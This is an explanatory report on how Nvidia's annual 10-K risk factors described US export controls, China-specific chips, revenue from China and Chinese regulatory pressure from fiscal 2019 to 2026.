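# Nvidia's 10-K risk factors on export controls and China, 2019–2026

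## The 10-K and Nvidia's warnings about China before the 2022 chip rules

Nvidia, based in Santa Clara, California, designs graphics processing units (GPUs), chips first used for video games and now used to train and run AI systems. China has long been one of its largest markets, and since 2022 the US government has restricted which of its chips can be exported there. Because its shares trade on a US exchange, Nvidia must file an annual report on Form 10-K with the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). The 10-K contains audited financial statements, a description of the business and a risk factors section (Item 1A), in which the company describes what could harm an investment in it.

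Item 105 of Regulation S-K, the SEC's rulebook for the non-financial parts of a filing, requires a company's risk factors section to discuss the material factors that make an investment in the company speculative or risky. A factor is material, roughly, if a reasonable investor would probably consider it important. The SEC discourages generic risks that any company could list. Since November 2020, companies that include them must put them at the end of the section under a separate heading, and any company whose section runs past 15 pages must add a summary. Item 105 does not require a probability or a dollar estimate, so an investor can learn from a 10-K warning that management thought a danger worth listing, but usually not how likely management thought it was.

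Between annual reports, companies update their risk factors in Form 10-Q, an unaudited report filed after each of the first three quarters, which need only give material changes. Nvidia's *Q1FY20 10-Q* (2019), signed on May 16, 2019, referred readers to the last 10-K and replaced only the risk factor on acquisitions, because the company had agreed in March to buy the Israeli networking company Mellanox for about $6.9 billion. The pandemic led to more changes a year later, when Nvidia's *Form 10-Q* (2020) added a risk factor on COVID-19 and revised several others. The warnings in force on a given day are therefore those in the last 10-K, as updated by any later 10-Qs.

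Nvidia's risk factors are cautious and long, and the law gives companies good reason to write that way. The Private Securities Litigation Reform Act of 1995 gives a company a "safe harbor" from private lawsuits over forward-looking statements that turn out wrong, provided that meaningful cautionary language accompanies them. At the front of its *Form 10-K* (2019), Nvidia claims this protection, lists the words that mark a forward-looking statement ("may," "will," "should," "could" and ten more) and refers readers to the risk factors for the cautions. The risk factors therefore serve as legal protection as well as disclosure. Companies have reason to include even dangers that may never arrive, since an extra warning only adds a paragraph and leaving out a danger that does arrive can bring a lawsuit.

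Nvidia's 2019 10-K reported that shareholders were suing the company over its statements about unsold inventory and demand from cryptocurrency miners. Risk warnings can help a company defend against such suits, which gives it a clear incentive to over-warn, although courts have let some suits proceed where a company wrote "could" about something that had already happened. The filing warned readers that they may lose "all or a part" of their investment, and extended the warning to risks "not presently known to us".

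### Fiscal years and the eight filings

Nvidia's fiscal year ends on the last Sunday in January and is named for the calendar year in which it ends. Fiscal year 2019 (FY2019) ran from January 29, 2018 to January 27, 2019, so eleven of its twelve months fell in 2018. Nvidia's *Form 10-K* (2024) covers the year that ended on January 28, 2024, most of which fell in 2023.

Nvidia files its 10-K some weeks after its fiscal year ends, so the risk factors can include events from after year-end. The FY2022 risk factors include Russia's invasion of Ukraine, which began on February 24, 2022, although the fiscal year ended on January 30.

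The table covers the eight filings from FY2019 to FY2026. The A100 and H100 were Nvidia's leading AI chips in 2022. Nvidia designed the A800, H800 and H20 for China, to stay under the US limits in force when each launched.

| Filing | Year ended | Filed | Main new item on China or export controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| FY2019 | January 27, 2019 | February 21, 2019 | Possible harm from rules under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 |
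| FY2020 | January 26, 2020 | February 2020 | Possible loss of customers through US trade restrictions |
| FY2021 | January 31, 2021 | February 26, 2021 | "Existing and potential trade wars" |
| FY2022 | January 30, 2022 | March 2022 | The Entity List; possible restrictions aimed at AI products |
| FY2023 | January 29, 2023 | February 2023 | License requirement for the A100 and H100 |
| FY2024 | January 28, 2024 | February 2024 | October 2023 rules, which reached the A800 and H800 |
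| FY2025 | January 26, 2025 | February 2025 | January 2025 rule on AI chip exports worldwide |
| FY2026 | January 25, 2026 | February 25, 2026 | April 2025 license requirement for the H20 |

### US export controls

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, writes and administers the controls on commercial goods that also have military uses. Its main tool is the license requirement, which bars a company from shipping a given product to a given country or customer without permission, which BIS can refuse. Some requirements depend on the product and its destination. For these, BIS sorts countries into groups, and China is in Country Group D:5, the group for countries under a US arms embargo. Other requirements depend on the buyer. The Entity List covers foreign organizations to which exports need a license, and BIS added Huawei, the Chinese maker of telecom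 equipment and chips, in May 2019. Releasing controlled technology to a foreign employee in the United States also counts as an export, known as a "deemed export", a term that recurs in Nvidia's filings.

### What Nvidia wrote from FY2019 to FY2022

The early risk factors mention China chiefly as a place where Nvidia sells and its suppliers work. Billings to China, including Hong Kong, made up 24% of revenue in FY2019. Nvidia's *Annual Review* (2020), which includes that year's 10-K, gives the share as 25% in FY2020, and its *2021 Annual Report* (2021), which also includes the year's 10-K, gives it as 23% in FY2021. Those shares amount to about $2.8 billion, $2.7 billion and $3.8 billion, so billings to China rose about 40% in FY2021 even though their share of revenue fell.

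These figures are a rough guide to how much Nvidia stood to lose. The company assigns revenue to the country it first bills, and it warned each year that the end customer might be somewhere else. A factory in China may buy a GPU, mount it on a graphics card and sell the card in Europe, and a server maker in Taiwan may buy one for a data center in China. Sales to Chinese users could therefore have been well above or well below the share billed to China.

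In the same three filings, Nvidia warned that it might fail to keep up with competition, "including in significant international markets such as China". Nvidia (2022) cut that phrase from its FY2022 10-K. It also dropped the China percentage from its passage on international operations, giving only the share of revenue from outside the United States, 84%. Nvidia therefore drew less attention to China as a market in its last 10-K before the chip rules than in the previous three. The cuts probably reflect general editing more than a changed view of China, since Nvidia condensed many of its risk factors that year.

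The list of places where Nvidia's suppliers work grew between FY2019 and FY2021. In FY2019 Nvidia said that component manufacturing and final assembly were concentrated in places "including Taiwan, China, and Korea", and that it relied on outside foundries such as Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company and Samsung to make its wafers, without long-term contracts. In FY2020 it added Hong Kong, through which a significant portion of its finished goods passed. It also added a paragraph on the new coronavirus, where it described China as an important end market as well as a place where it had staff and suppliers. In FY2021, after buying Mellanox, it added Israel to the list.

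For three years Nvidia discussed this dependence mostly in terms of accidents, in a risk factor headed "Business disruptions could harm our business" that also covered earthquakes, typhoons and power cuts. In FY2022 Nvidia listed the same five places, among others, but warned of "geopolitical tensions and conflicts worldwide" and the regulation that might follow. It also added "export controls" to its list of consequences, alongside trade policies and import duties.

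The business-disruptions factor had also covered tariffs and trade restrictions. In FY2019 Nvidia warned that changes in law could lead to "trade sanctions, the imposition of import duties or tariffs", controls on imports or exports, or other retaliation. The warning was conditional and general enough to apply to almost any company with factories abroad. It did not mention the tariffs that the United States and China had been putting on each other's goods since July 2018.

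Nvidia's one example was more specific, warning that regulations to implement the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 "could have an adverse ...". That law gave BIS its present statutory authority and directed the government to identify "emerging and foundational technologies" to control, an obvious concern for a company that sells AI chips. Nvidia did not explain the connection. It repeated the sentence word for word in FY2020 and FY2021. In FY2021 it also added "existing and potential trade wars" to a list of events that unsettle markets, alongside elections and social unrest, and said that trade measures might affect the timing of its shipments.

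The more telling change came in FY2020, in a risk factor absent from the previous year's 10-K, on Nvidia's dependence on a limited number of customers. Nvidia wrote that its results would probably suffer if "U.S. trade restrictions" kept it from selling to a customer. BIS had put Huawei on the Entity List nine months earlier, and the warning seems to allude to that. But Nvidia mentioned neither Huawei nor the Entity List there, or in its passages on trade and international operations. The only customer it identified was the US computer maker Dell, at 11% of revenue. Investors could learn that trade restrictions might stop sales to a customer, but they had no way to judge which customer or how much revenue was at stake. Nvidia repeated the warning in FY2021 and reduced it to a clause in FY2022.

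Nvidia signed its May 2019 10-Q on the day the Huawei listing took effect, and reported no material change to its risk factors apart from the one on acquisitions. Because the timing was so close, the lack of other changes is weak evidence of what management thought about the listing.

The risk factors in Nvidia's FY2020 10-K still described trade tension with China as something that could hurt the company. In his April 2020 letter to shareholders, bound in the same volume, chief executive Jensen Huang said it already had. He wrote that as the fiscal year began, growth "was stopped in its tracks" by a collapse in the cryptocurrency market, a pause in spending by the largest data center operators and "a rapidly deteriorating trade environment with China". Revenue for the year fell 7%, to $10.9 billion.

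The difference arises partly because the letter looks back at a bad start to the year, and a chief executive has some interest in blaming events outside the company. The billing figures also do not show that the damage was concentrated in China. Revenue billed there fell by roughly 3%, less than total revenue, though rounding and the billing method make the comparison imprecise. Still, Nvidia could describe past harm in its risk factors. It told investors in FY2020 that misjudging demand "may and have resulted in" a slow sell-off of inventory, "as we experienced with our mid-range gaming GPUs", but it made no such admission about trade with China.

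In its FY2022 10-K, Nvidia moved export controls from a risk factor that also covered natural disasters to one on laws and regulations. It dropped the Export Control Reform Act example and the mention of trade wars from its passages on trade, and added the Entity List. Nvidia warned that government action could affect its ability to do business with listed organizations without an export license, and noted that the list "is expected to change from time to time". It also warned that employees, contractors or partners might break export rules despite its policies, and that it might be held responsible.

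The 10-K gave Russia as its example of a market that had actually closed. Nvidia said it had recently stopped product sales there because of the sanctions and export restrictions that followed the invasion of Ukraine. The only recent measure specific to China in this risk factor was the Chinese government's limits on the time people spend playing games, which Nvidia thought might hurt its gaming business.

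Nvidia did not identify any of its chips as restricted in these trade passages, from FY2019 to FY2022. It did discuss particular products when it saw a particular risk. In the FY2022 passage on cryptocurrency, it described the GeForce cards on which it had limited Ethereum mining, the separate processors it sold to miners, and what would happen if someone defeated the limit. Its export warnings had no comparable detail, which is consistent with the rules at the time, since BIS had not yet singled out Nvidia's AI chips.

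One sentence in the FY2022 10-K nevertheless went beyond boilerplate. Nvidia wrote that the "increasing focus on the strategic importance of AI technologies" might lead to restrictions on products that enable AI, including "some or all of our product and service offerings", which could limit its ability to serve demand abroad. Nvidia did not specify there which government would act or which country would lose access. In August 2022, five months after the filing, the US government told Nvidia that it would need licenses to send the A100 and H100 to China.

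## How each export rule and each China chip entered the filings

Nvidia received the notice on August 26, 2022. It required a license to send the A100, the H100 or any system containing them, such as Nvidia's DGX computers, to China, Hong Kong or Russia. It also applied to any future Nvidia chip that roughly matched the A100 in both computing performance and the speed of its links to other chips. On October 7, BIS published a similar rule for all exporters.

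In its FY2023 10-K, Nvidia described the government's direct notice to the company and the rule published six weeks later as one event. It wrote that "during the third quarter of fiscal year 2023" the government had announced restrictions aimed at China's semiconductor and supercomputing industries. It listed the A100, the H100, systems containing either chip, and the A100X, which combines an A100 with a network processor. The quarter ran from August to October, so investors could not tell from this passage that Nvidia had received a direct notice before the rule, although it had disclosed the notice separately within days of receiving it.

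Nvidia kept the FY2022 sentence about the strategic importance of AI but changed its verb. It now wrote that the focus on AI "has already resulted in regulatory restrictions", and it called further export controls on GPUs "increasingly likely". Its earlier trade warnings had included no such estimate of likelihood.

In the FY2023 10-K, Nvidia also named the first of its China-specific chips, saying it was offering Chinese customers alternatives that needed no license, "such as our new A800 offering". It said the license requirement covered future chips above certain thresholds for peak performance and chip-to-chip communication, but didn't give the thresholds. Under the October 2022 rule, a chip needed a license if it scored at least 4,800 on BIS's measure of computing power and could also exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more. The A100 met both conditions. The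 A800 had the same computing power, but Nvidia slowed its links to 400 gigabytes per second, so it met only the first condition.

Nvidia did the same with the H100, cutting its link speed from 900 to 400 gigabytes per second to make the H800. The H800 came out in March 2023, just after the FY2023 filing. By the time Nvidia filed its next 10-K, the H800 needed a license too, so it first appeared in the annual risk factors as a restricted product.

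Nvidia also wrote in its FY2023 10-K that it was "required to transition certain operations out of China (including Hong Kong)", and that the move could hurt its research, supply and distribution. The U.S. government had allowed it to handle A100 and H100 orders through its Hong Kong facility until September 1, 2023.

### The October 2023 thresholds

In July 2023 the government told Nvidia that the license requirement for some A100 and H100 products now also covered certain customers and other regions, "including some countries in the Middle East". Nvidia added one sentence about this to its FY2024 10-K, without naming the customers or countries.

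BIS made the larger change in October 2023, in a rule it presented as a way to close loopholes. The rule kept the China-wide license requirements of 2022, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *More Products and Countries Added to Export Restrictions on Advanced Chips* (2023). BIS dropped the test of chip-to-chip speed, which had left the A800 and H800 outside the 2022 controls, and relied on two measures of the chip itself.

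Total processing performance is the number of operations a chip can perform per second, in trillions, multiplied by the bit length of each operation. A combined multiplication and addition counts as two operations. Multiplying by bit length makes scores comparable across levels of precision. For example, the H100 can perform about 989 trillion 16-bit operations per second or about 1,979 trillion 8-bit ones, and either figure gives a score of roughly 15,800.

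Performance density is a chip's total processing performance divided by its die area in square millimeters, counting only the area made with advanced transistors. BIS added this measure to stop buyers from building a powerful system out of many small chips that each stayed under the main limit.

A data center chip fell into the upper band if it met either of these conditions:

- total processing performance of 4,800 or more
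- total processing performance of 1,600 or more and performance density of 5.92 or more

It fell into the lower band if it met either of these:

- total processing performance from 2,400 to just under 4,800 and performance density from 1.6 to just under 5.92
- total processing performance of 1,600 or more and performance density from 3.2 to just under 5.92

Exporters needed a license to ship chips in the upper band to China. For chips in the lower band, they could instead notify BIS in advance under a procedure called Notified Advanced Computing, and BIS could then allow the shipment or require a license.

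The table gives approximate values for the main versions of each chip, using Nvidia's specifications.

| Chip | Total processing performance | Performance density | Link to other chips (GB/s) | Memory bandwidth (TB/s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | 6.0 | 600 | 2.0 |
| A800 | 4,992 | 6.0 | 400 | 2.0 |
| H100 | 15,832 | 19.4 | 900 | 3.35 |
| H800 | 15,832 | 19.4 | 400 | 3.35 |
| H20 | 2,368 | 2.9 | 900 | 4.0 |
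| H200 | 15,832 | 19.4 | 900 | 4.8 |

The H100 scores more than three times the 4,800 limit. The A800 exceeds the limit by only 4%, but that was enough to restrict it because the new rule had no link-speed test. In its FY2024 10-K, Nvidia listed eight products above the new thresholds: the A100, A800, H100, H800, L4, L40, L40S and RTX 4090. The L4 scores only about 1,940, but its die is so small that its density is around 6.6, which puts it in the upper band. BIS exempted chips not designed or marketed for data centers only if they scored below 4,800, so the RTX 4090, a gaming card that scores almost 5,300, did not qualify.

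Nvidia designed the H20 to pass all of these tests. Its computing power score of 2,368 is 32 points below 2,400, so the first part of the lower band does not apply. Because the score is above 1,600, the chip must also pass the density test. The H20 has the same die area as the H100, 814 square millimeters, with much of the computing circuitry switched off. Its density is therefore about 2.9 (2,368 divided by 814), under the limit of 3.2. The same computing power on a die smaller than about 740 square millimeters would have put the chip in the lower band.

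Nvidia did not name the H20 in the passage on export rules in its FY2024 or FY2025 risk factors. In FY2024 it wrote that it was working on new data center products, including some that needed neither a license nor advance notice, and in FY2025 it wrote that it had expanded its range to include such products. It had been more open about the A800 in FY2023. An investor who read only that passage in FY2024 or FY2025 would not have known that Nvidia's remaining data center business in China relied heavily on one chip, or how close that chip was to the export limits.

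### Licenses, Hong Kong and the supply chain in FY2024

The October 2023 rule was due to take effect on November 17. On October 23 the government told Nvidia that the rule applied immediately to the A100, A800, H100, H800 and L40S, so Nvidia lost more than three weeks in which it could have shipped them. In its FY2024 10-K, Nvidia reported the date without comment. In its FY2025 10-K, it added in brackets that the notice had removed "the grace period granted by the official rule".

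The rule also extended the license requirement beyond China and the rest of Country Group D:5 to groups D:1 and D:4, which include Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates and Vietnam. It applied as well to any company that was headquartered in a D:5 country or had an ultimate parent headquartered there, wherever the chips were going. For example, shipping chips to a Chinese company's data center in Singapore required a license, even though Singapore was outside the listed groups.

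In FY2023, Nvidia warned only that licenses might be slow, refused or burdened with conditions. In FY2024, it said it had received no licenses to ship the restricted products to China and no approvals for customers there through the Notified Advanced Computing process. It complained that the government decided on applications in a closed process without clear standards or any means of review. In FY2025, it called the license conditions for D:1 and D:4 countries onerous, even for small systems that could not train the most advanced AI models.

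Nvidia's warnings about its operations changed in a similar way. In its FY2023 filing, Nvidia wrote that it was "required" to move some work out of China and Hong Kong. In FY2024, it wrote that it had moved part of its testing, validation, supply and distribution. It still stored a substantial portion of its products in Hong Kong and distributed them from there, and it warned that export controls might disrupt this.

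US export rules treat Hong Kong as part of China, so if BIS restricts a gaming chip, Nvidia may need a license to move it into a Hong Kong warehouse even if the eventual buyer is in Germany. In FY2024, Nvidia warned that wider controls on gaming products could reduce sales even in Europe and the United States. A rule aimed at AI had already applied to the RTX 4090, which was sold mainly to gamers. Nvidia also warned that limits on deemed exports to its foreign staff could slow its research.

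### From one event to a chronology

Nvidia usually added descriptions of new rules without rewriting those of old ones. In FY2024 and FY2025, it repeated the paragraph about the third quarter of FY2023 almost word for word, then added the July and October 2023 measures. In both years it still wrote that the requirement covered chips above thresholds for peak performance and chip-to-chip communication, although BIS had dropped the chip-to-chip test from its general rule in October 2023.

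In its FY2024 10-K, Nvidia removed the A100X from the list and stopped describing the A800 as an alternative. It also removed warnings that Chinese customers might not want its alternative products and that it might then have excess inventory. Nvidia replaced these passages with a warning that if the government changed the rules again, the company might be unable to sell its stock or develop replacements, "effectively excluding us from all or part of the China market".

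In FY2025 Nvidia turned the passage into an explicit chronology that opened with "a series of shifting and expanding export control restrictions" over three years. It also added export restrictions to the risk factor's heading and its new Blackwell chips to the products that needed a license under the October 2023 rule. Most of the new text covered a rule that had not yet taken full effect.

The outgoing Biden administration announced the AI Diffusion rule on January 13, 2025. The rule created a worldwide license requirement for advanced AI chips and for the weights of closed AI models trained with more than 10^26 operations, according to Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework*. Weights are the numerical values a model learns in training, and a closed model is one whose developer does not publish them. The rule sorted countries into three tiers.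 A small group of allies had the easiest access, and arms-embargoed countries had almost none. Access for the countries in between, which Nvidia counted at more than 150, would depend on licenses, exceptions and approved data center operators.

Nvidia listed six ways the rule could hurt it, including a smaller market, higher costs and retaliation by other governments. It argued that companies approved to build data centers abroad might favor their own chips "rather than selecting products based on merit". Nvidia publicly opposed the rule at the time, and the passage reads partly as an argument against it. Nvidia also cautioned that the requirement would apply after 120 days "unless modified".

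In May 2025, days before companies had to comply, BIS announced that it would not enforce the rule and would replace it. Most of Nvidia's new export-control text in FY2025 concerned a rule that never took full effect. But the rule remained on the books, and Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes a long period of uncertainty over which parts were still valid. The older controls also stayed in place. Greenberg Traurig's *Enforcement Pause Has Limits* reports that BIS had to confirm this in guidance of May 31, 2026, which said that companies with Chinese headquarters or parents still needed licenses for chips sent to them in other countries.

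### The H20 and H200 licenses

By then the government had restricted the H20. As Nvidia (2025) reported with its first-quarter results, officials told it on April 9, 2025 that it needed a license to export the chip to China, which led to a $4.5 billion charge. The requirement also covered other chips that matched the H20's memory bandwidth, its interconnect bandwidth (the speed of its links to other chips) or a combination of the two. The government said it was concerned that Chinese buyers might use the chips in a supercomputer or divert them to one.

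Neither of the October 2023 measures covered memory or links, the H20's strengths. The H20 had about 15% of the H100's computing power, but the same links and roughly 20% more memory bandwidth. Bandwidth matters especially when people use a trained model, because the chip has to read a large part of the model from memory for each new piece of text, and this often limits the speed of output more than calculation does. The H20 was therefore much less useful than the H100 for training a large model, but could compete with it at running one. Its fast links also let many H20s work together, which made the chip more useful in a supercomputer. The new test used the H20's own bandwidth as the standard, so the chip could not pass it.

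In its FY2026 10-K, Nvidia added that the US government had granted licenses in August 2025 to ship "certain H20 products to certain China-based customers". Nvidia said in its quarterly report that month that officials expected the government to receive 15% or more of the revenue from these sales, but had not published a regulation requiring it. This raised a legal question because the US Constitution bars taxes on exports.

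The H200 has the H100's computing power and more memory bandwidth, so it far exceeds every limit that the H20 was designed to meet. A BIS rule effective January 15, 2026 nevertheless made it eligible for a license. According to Baker McKenzie's *BIS Revises License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities*, BIS moved from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review for certain chips exported from the United States to China and Macau. To qualify, chips had to have a total processing performance below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6.5 terabytes per second.

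The rule in the Federal Register (2026) caps total shipments of a product to China and Macau at half the amount shipped to customers for use in the United States. The exporter must show that Chinese orders will not take factory capacity from American buyers. An independent laboratory must test every shipment before it leaves the country, and the applicant must list remote users from China and seven other places.

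Nvidia reported in its FY2026 10-K that it had received a license in February 2026 for "small amounts" of H200s for specific Chinese customers. The chips must pass through the United States for inspection, and Nvidia said they would incur a 25% tariff on entry. Most of Nvidia's chips come from Taiwan, so the inspection requirement turns a direct sale to China into a US import followed by an export. The US government can then collect its share as an import duty, which probably avoids the constitutional problem with the 15% payment. When it filed, Nvidia had not made any H200 sales under the program and did not know whether China would let the chips in.

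### Chip tracking, remote access and the November 2026 rule

Nvidia had been warning since FY2024 about controls on what customers do with chips after buying them. That year it wrote that the government had already imposed conditions to stop foreign firms from building large GPU clusters and renting them out. Its examples were export license terms limiting how chips could be used and requirements for "chip tracking and throttling mechanisms", which could disable or slow a GPU in certain circumstances. It also warned of possible controls on networking equipment, because large clusters need fast connections.

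These warnings went beyond China. A cloud company in another country might hesitate to buy chips that could stop working if it served certain customers. Nvidia also warned that controls could make its own and its customers' cloud services more expensive to provide "even outside China".

Nvidia also warned about measures that governments had only proposed. In FY2024 it wrote that governments were considering restrictions on the hardware, software and systems used to develop the most advanced AI models, and in FY2025 it added that some governments had imposed them. The Chip Security Act, introduced in Congress in May 2025, would require exporters to ensure that the location of advanced chips can be verified. The Remote Access Security Act, which would bring the rental of computing power under export controls, passed the House by 369 votes to 22, according to Introl's *BIS Export Policy Shift*.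 Neither bill was law when Nvidia filed its FY2026 10-K.

Through remote access, a Chinese company can rent time on restricted chips in a country such as Malaysia without importing them. BIS closed much of this gap with a rule that took effect on November 19, 2026, almost nine months after Nvidia's latest 10-K. BIS (2026) said the rule would prevent companies from using data centers in third countries to get around its restrictions on physical shipments.

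The rule requires a license to send advanced chips anywhere in the world if the exporter knows that a data center will use them to provide "significant" computing power to companies whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in Macau or a D:5 country. The threshold is a combined total processing performance of 12 million, or about 760 H100s, which is small for a modern AI data center. Morrison Foerster explains that data centers that share work over a network count together, and that a license may also be necessary when chips already abroad are transferred or put to a different use.

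In the same rule, BIS formally rescinded most of the AI Diffusion rule, 18 months after announcing that it would not enforce it. BIS also added license requirements for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, citing the risk of diversion, but excluded qualifying buyers with US headquarters or US parents. Data centers that were already above the threshold with Chinese customers have 90 days, until February 17, 2027, to obtain a license to continue serving them. Nvidia normally files its 10-K around that date.

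## Lost sales, Chinese competitors and Chinese regulators in the filings

In its risk factors, Nvidia describes how a blocked sale to China leads to further harm. When a license requirement stops it from shipping a chip there, the chips it has already made or ordered for Chinese customers lose much of their value. Those customers buy from other suppliers or design their own chips. The other suppliers gain revenue and software developers, which helps them compete with Nvidia in other countries too.

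Inventory can suddenly lose its value because Nvidia commits to production early. Nvidia (2026) wrote in its FY2026 10-K that lead times had sometimes exceeded 12 months and that it had placed orders it could not cancel. A China-specific chip is also hard to sell elsewhere, since customers who can legally buy the full version have little reason to buy a slower one.

Developers matter because much AI software relies on CUDA, Nvidia's programming platform, and must be changed before it can run on another company's chips. A customer that has made those changes has less reason to return to Nvidia, and if it publishes its code, others can switch with less work.

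### Revenue from China

The table gives Nvidia's revenue from China, including Hong Kong, in billions of dollars. Through FY2025, Nvidia assigned revenue to countries by the customer's billing location. During FY2026, it switched to the location of the customer's headquarters and recalculated FY2024 and FY2025 to match.

| Fiscal year | Total revenue | China, by billing location | Share | China, by headquarters | Share |
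|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FY2019 | 11.7 | 2.8 | 24% | – | – |
| FY2020 | 10.9 | 2.7 | 25% | – | – |
| FY2021 | 16.7 | 3.9 | 23% | – | – |
| FY2022 | 26.9 | 7.1 | 26% | – | – |
| FY2023 | 27.0 | 5.8 | 21% | – | – |
| FY2024 | 60.9 | 10.3 | 17% | 12.3 | 20% |
| FY2025 | 130.5 | 17.1 | 13% | 25.0 | 19% |
| FY2026 | 215.9 | – | – | 19.7 | 9% |

Revenue from China fell 21% between FY2025 and FY2026 when counted by headquarters in both years. The $19.7 billion reported in the FY2026 10-K is 15% higher than the $17.1 billion in the previous one, but Nvidia changed its method between the two filings, so comparing these figures directly is misleading.

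Neither method tracks where the chips go. In FY2025, Nvidia billed 18% of its revenue to customers in Singapore, but shipments there came to less than 2%, because companies centralized their invoices there. When sales are counted by headquarters, a sale to a Chinese computer maker counts as Chinese even if the machines end up in Europe. Switching to headquarters added a net $7.9 billion to China's total for FY2025. Most of that is probably sales to Chinese companies that Nvidia had billed elsewhere, but Nvidia did not publish a breakdown.

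Both series also combine AI chips with gaming cards, networking equipment and everything else Nvidia sells, so they measure the effect of the rules only roughly. Revenue from China fell 19% in FY2023, but the first chip rule applied only for the last five months of the year, and Nvidia's worldwide gaming revenue fell 27% that year. Nvidia estimated in August 2022 that the new requirement put about $400 million of sales to China at risk in that quarter.

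The effect of the October 2023 rule is clearer, because Nvidia gave figures for data centers alone. China and the other places affected had supplied about 20% to 25% of data center revenue in the preceding quarters. In the quarter that ended in January 2024, China's share was down to a mid-single-digit percentage, and Nvidia expected about the same in the next quarter. Data center revenue in the January quarter was $18.4 billion, so a 5% share would be roughly $0.9 billion. That revenue was still 27% higher than in the previous quarter. Nvidia could not make enough chips to meet demand at the time, so it could usually sell the chips barred from China to other buyers.

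Revenue billed to China rose 66% in FY2025, when Nvidia was selling the H20 there. China's share of total revenue still fell because sales elsewhere grew faster.

### The H20 charge

Nvidia sold $4.6 billion of H20s in the first quarter of FY2026 before the April 2025 license requirement. It could not ship another $2.5 billion that quarter, and it estimated lost sales of about $8 billion in the next. It also took a $4.5 billion charge for H20 inventory and purchase commitments. Nvidia had warned in April that the charge might reach $5.5 billion, but it found other uses for some of the materials.

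Adding these amounts together would overstate the damage, because the lost sales are revenue and the charge is the cost of chips and parts, some of which Nvidia would have used up in making those sales. Nvidia later recovered a little of the loss when it sold about $650 million of H20s to a customer outside China and reversed $180 million of the charge.

The $4.5 billion H20 charge reduced Nvidia's gross margin, the share of revenue left after production costs, to 60.5% for one quarter. By Nvidia's figures, it would have been about 71% without the charge. For the full year, gross margin fell from 75.0% to 71.1%. In the 10-K's *Management's Discussion and Analysis*, management first cited the move to selling complete Blackwell systems and then the H20 charge. The charge equals about two percentage points of the year's $215.9 billion in revenue, or roughly half the drop.

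The US licenses granted in August 2025 did not restore Nvidia's H20 sales in China. The company sold about $60 million of licensed H20s in FY2026, little more than 1% of what it had sold in the ten weeks before the license requirement. In November 2025, chief financial officer Colette Kress told analysts that large orders had not come because of geopolitical issues and growing competition in China.

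Nvidia was no more confident about the H200, warning in FY2026 that it might be unable to pass the 25% tariff on to Chinese customers and that licensed sales could expose it to lawsuits and higher costs. Its quarterly outlooks through November 2026 assumed no data center compute revenue from China. That category includes AI chips and the systems built around them, but not networking equipment.

### From possible harm to "effectively foreclosed"

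Nvidia's language about competitors grew stronger over the same years. In FY2023 the company warned that the licensing process might benefit some competitors and encourage customers in China to look for alternatives. A year later, Nvidia (2024) listed Huawei as a competitor in four of five groups: suppliers of AI chips, cloud companies that design their own, makers of Arm-based central processors, and networking companies. Reuters reported at the time that Nvidia had never before identified Huawei as a top competitor.

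The list appears in the 10-K's business section, not its risk factors, and also includes Alibaba and Baidu among the cloud companies. Nvidia kept Huawei in the same four groups in FY2025 and FY2026. It did not list a specialist Chinese AI chipmaker, such as Cambricon, in any of the three years.

In its FY2024 10-K, Nvidia also warned that export controls might encourage customers outside China to "design-out" US chips, meaning to develop products that do not use them. A manufacturer that sells one product worldwide may prefer a slower chip if a new US rule is unlikely to keep it out of some markets.

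In FY2025 Nvidia wrote that "excessive or shifting export controls" had already had this effect and led foreign governments to ask its customers to buy from competitors. In FY2026 it removed "excessive or shifting" and blamed export controls in general. It also said that licensing had "already" benefited competitors, rather than that it "may benefit" them, and that the licensing process was pushing customers in China, the Middle East and other regions toward alternatives.

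In FY2026, Nvidia stated for the first time in a 10-K that by year-end it was "effectively foreclosed from competing in China's data center computing/compute market", after two years of warning that it could lose that market. It added that this had helped competitors build larger developer and customer ecosystems "to challenge us worldwide".

Nvidia's statement about foreclosure is compatible with the $19.7 billion of revenue from China in the same filing, because the statement covers only data center compute at the end of the year. The H20 accounts for less than $5 billion of that revenue, even if every H20 sold before April went to a Chinese company. The other $15 billion or so presumably came from gaming cards, networking and other products, and from Chinese companies that resold or used their purchases outside China.

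### China's antitrust case

China's antitrust authority, the State Administration for Market Regulation (SAMR), approved Nvidia's purchase of Mellanox in April 2020 on conditions. Nvidia had to keep supplying its GPU accelerators and Mellanox's networking equipment to China on fair, reasonable and non-discriminatory terms. It could not force customers to buy the two together or treat them worse for buying only one. It also had to keep its products compatible with other companies' equipment. Such conditions are typical when the merging companies' products work together. SAMR set them more than two years before the first US chip rule.

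China's market regulator, SAMR, announced an investigation of Nvidia in December 2024. In its FY2025 10-K, Nvidia said Chinese regulators were examining whether complying with US export controls "discriminates unfairly against customers in the China market". On September 15, 2025, SAMR announced a preliminary finding that Nvidia had broken China's antitrust law and the conditions on its Mellanox acquisition, and said it would investigate further.

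SAMR's brief public statement did not explain what Nvidia had done wrong. Nvidia wrote in its FY2026 10-K that the offense was selling "degraded products" to China to comply with US controls. SAMR made its announcement while US and Chinese officials held trade talks in Madrid, so it may have been partly a bargaining move. Nvidia warned of fines, limits on its business in China and orders affecting its networking products.

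If Nvidia's account is right, it has no safe option in China. Selling its best chips there without a license would break US law. SAMR objected to Nvidia selling slower ones, and leaving the market could break the promise to keep supplying it. Nvidia would have a safe option only if one of the governments changed its position. In FY2026, Nvidia wrote that it could not offer a competitive data center product that both governments would approve.

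In FY2026 Nvidia also reported requests for information from competition authorities in the European Union, the United States, the United Kingdom, South Korea and China, and an inquiry by the French authority. These concern matters such as Nvidia's allocation of scarce chips and its investments in AI companies, and Nvidia did not link them to export controls.

### Other pressure from Beijing

Nvidia reported several other Chinese measures that could close the market even if the United States reopened it. In FY2025 it described a Chinese government agency's Action Plan that endorsed standards for data center chips' computing performance per watt and per unit of memory bandwidth. Nvidia warned that, depending on how China applied the plan, it might be unable to design a chip that qualified.

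If the standards favor more computation on both measures, they are a particular problem for the H20, which has only about an eighth of the H100's computing power per unit of memory bandwidth. The changes Nvidia made to meet the US limits would count against the chip in China.

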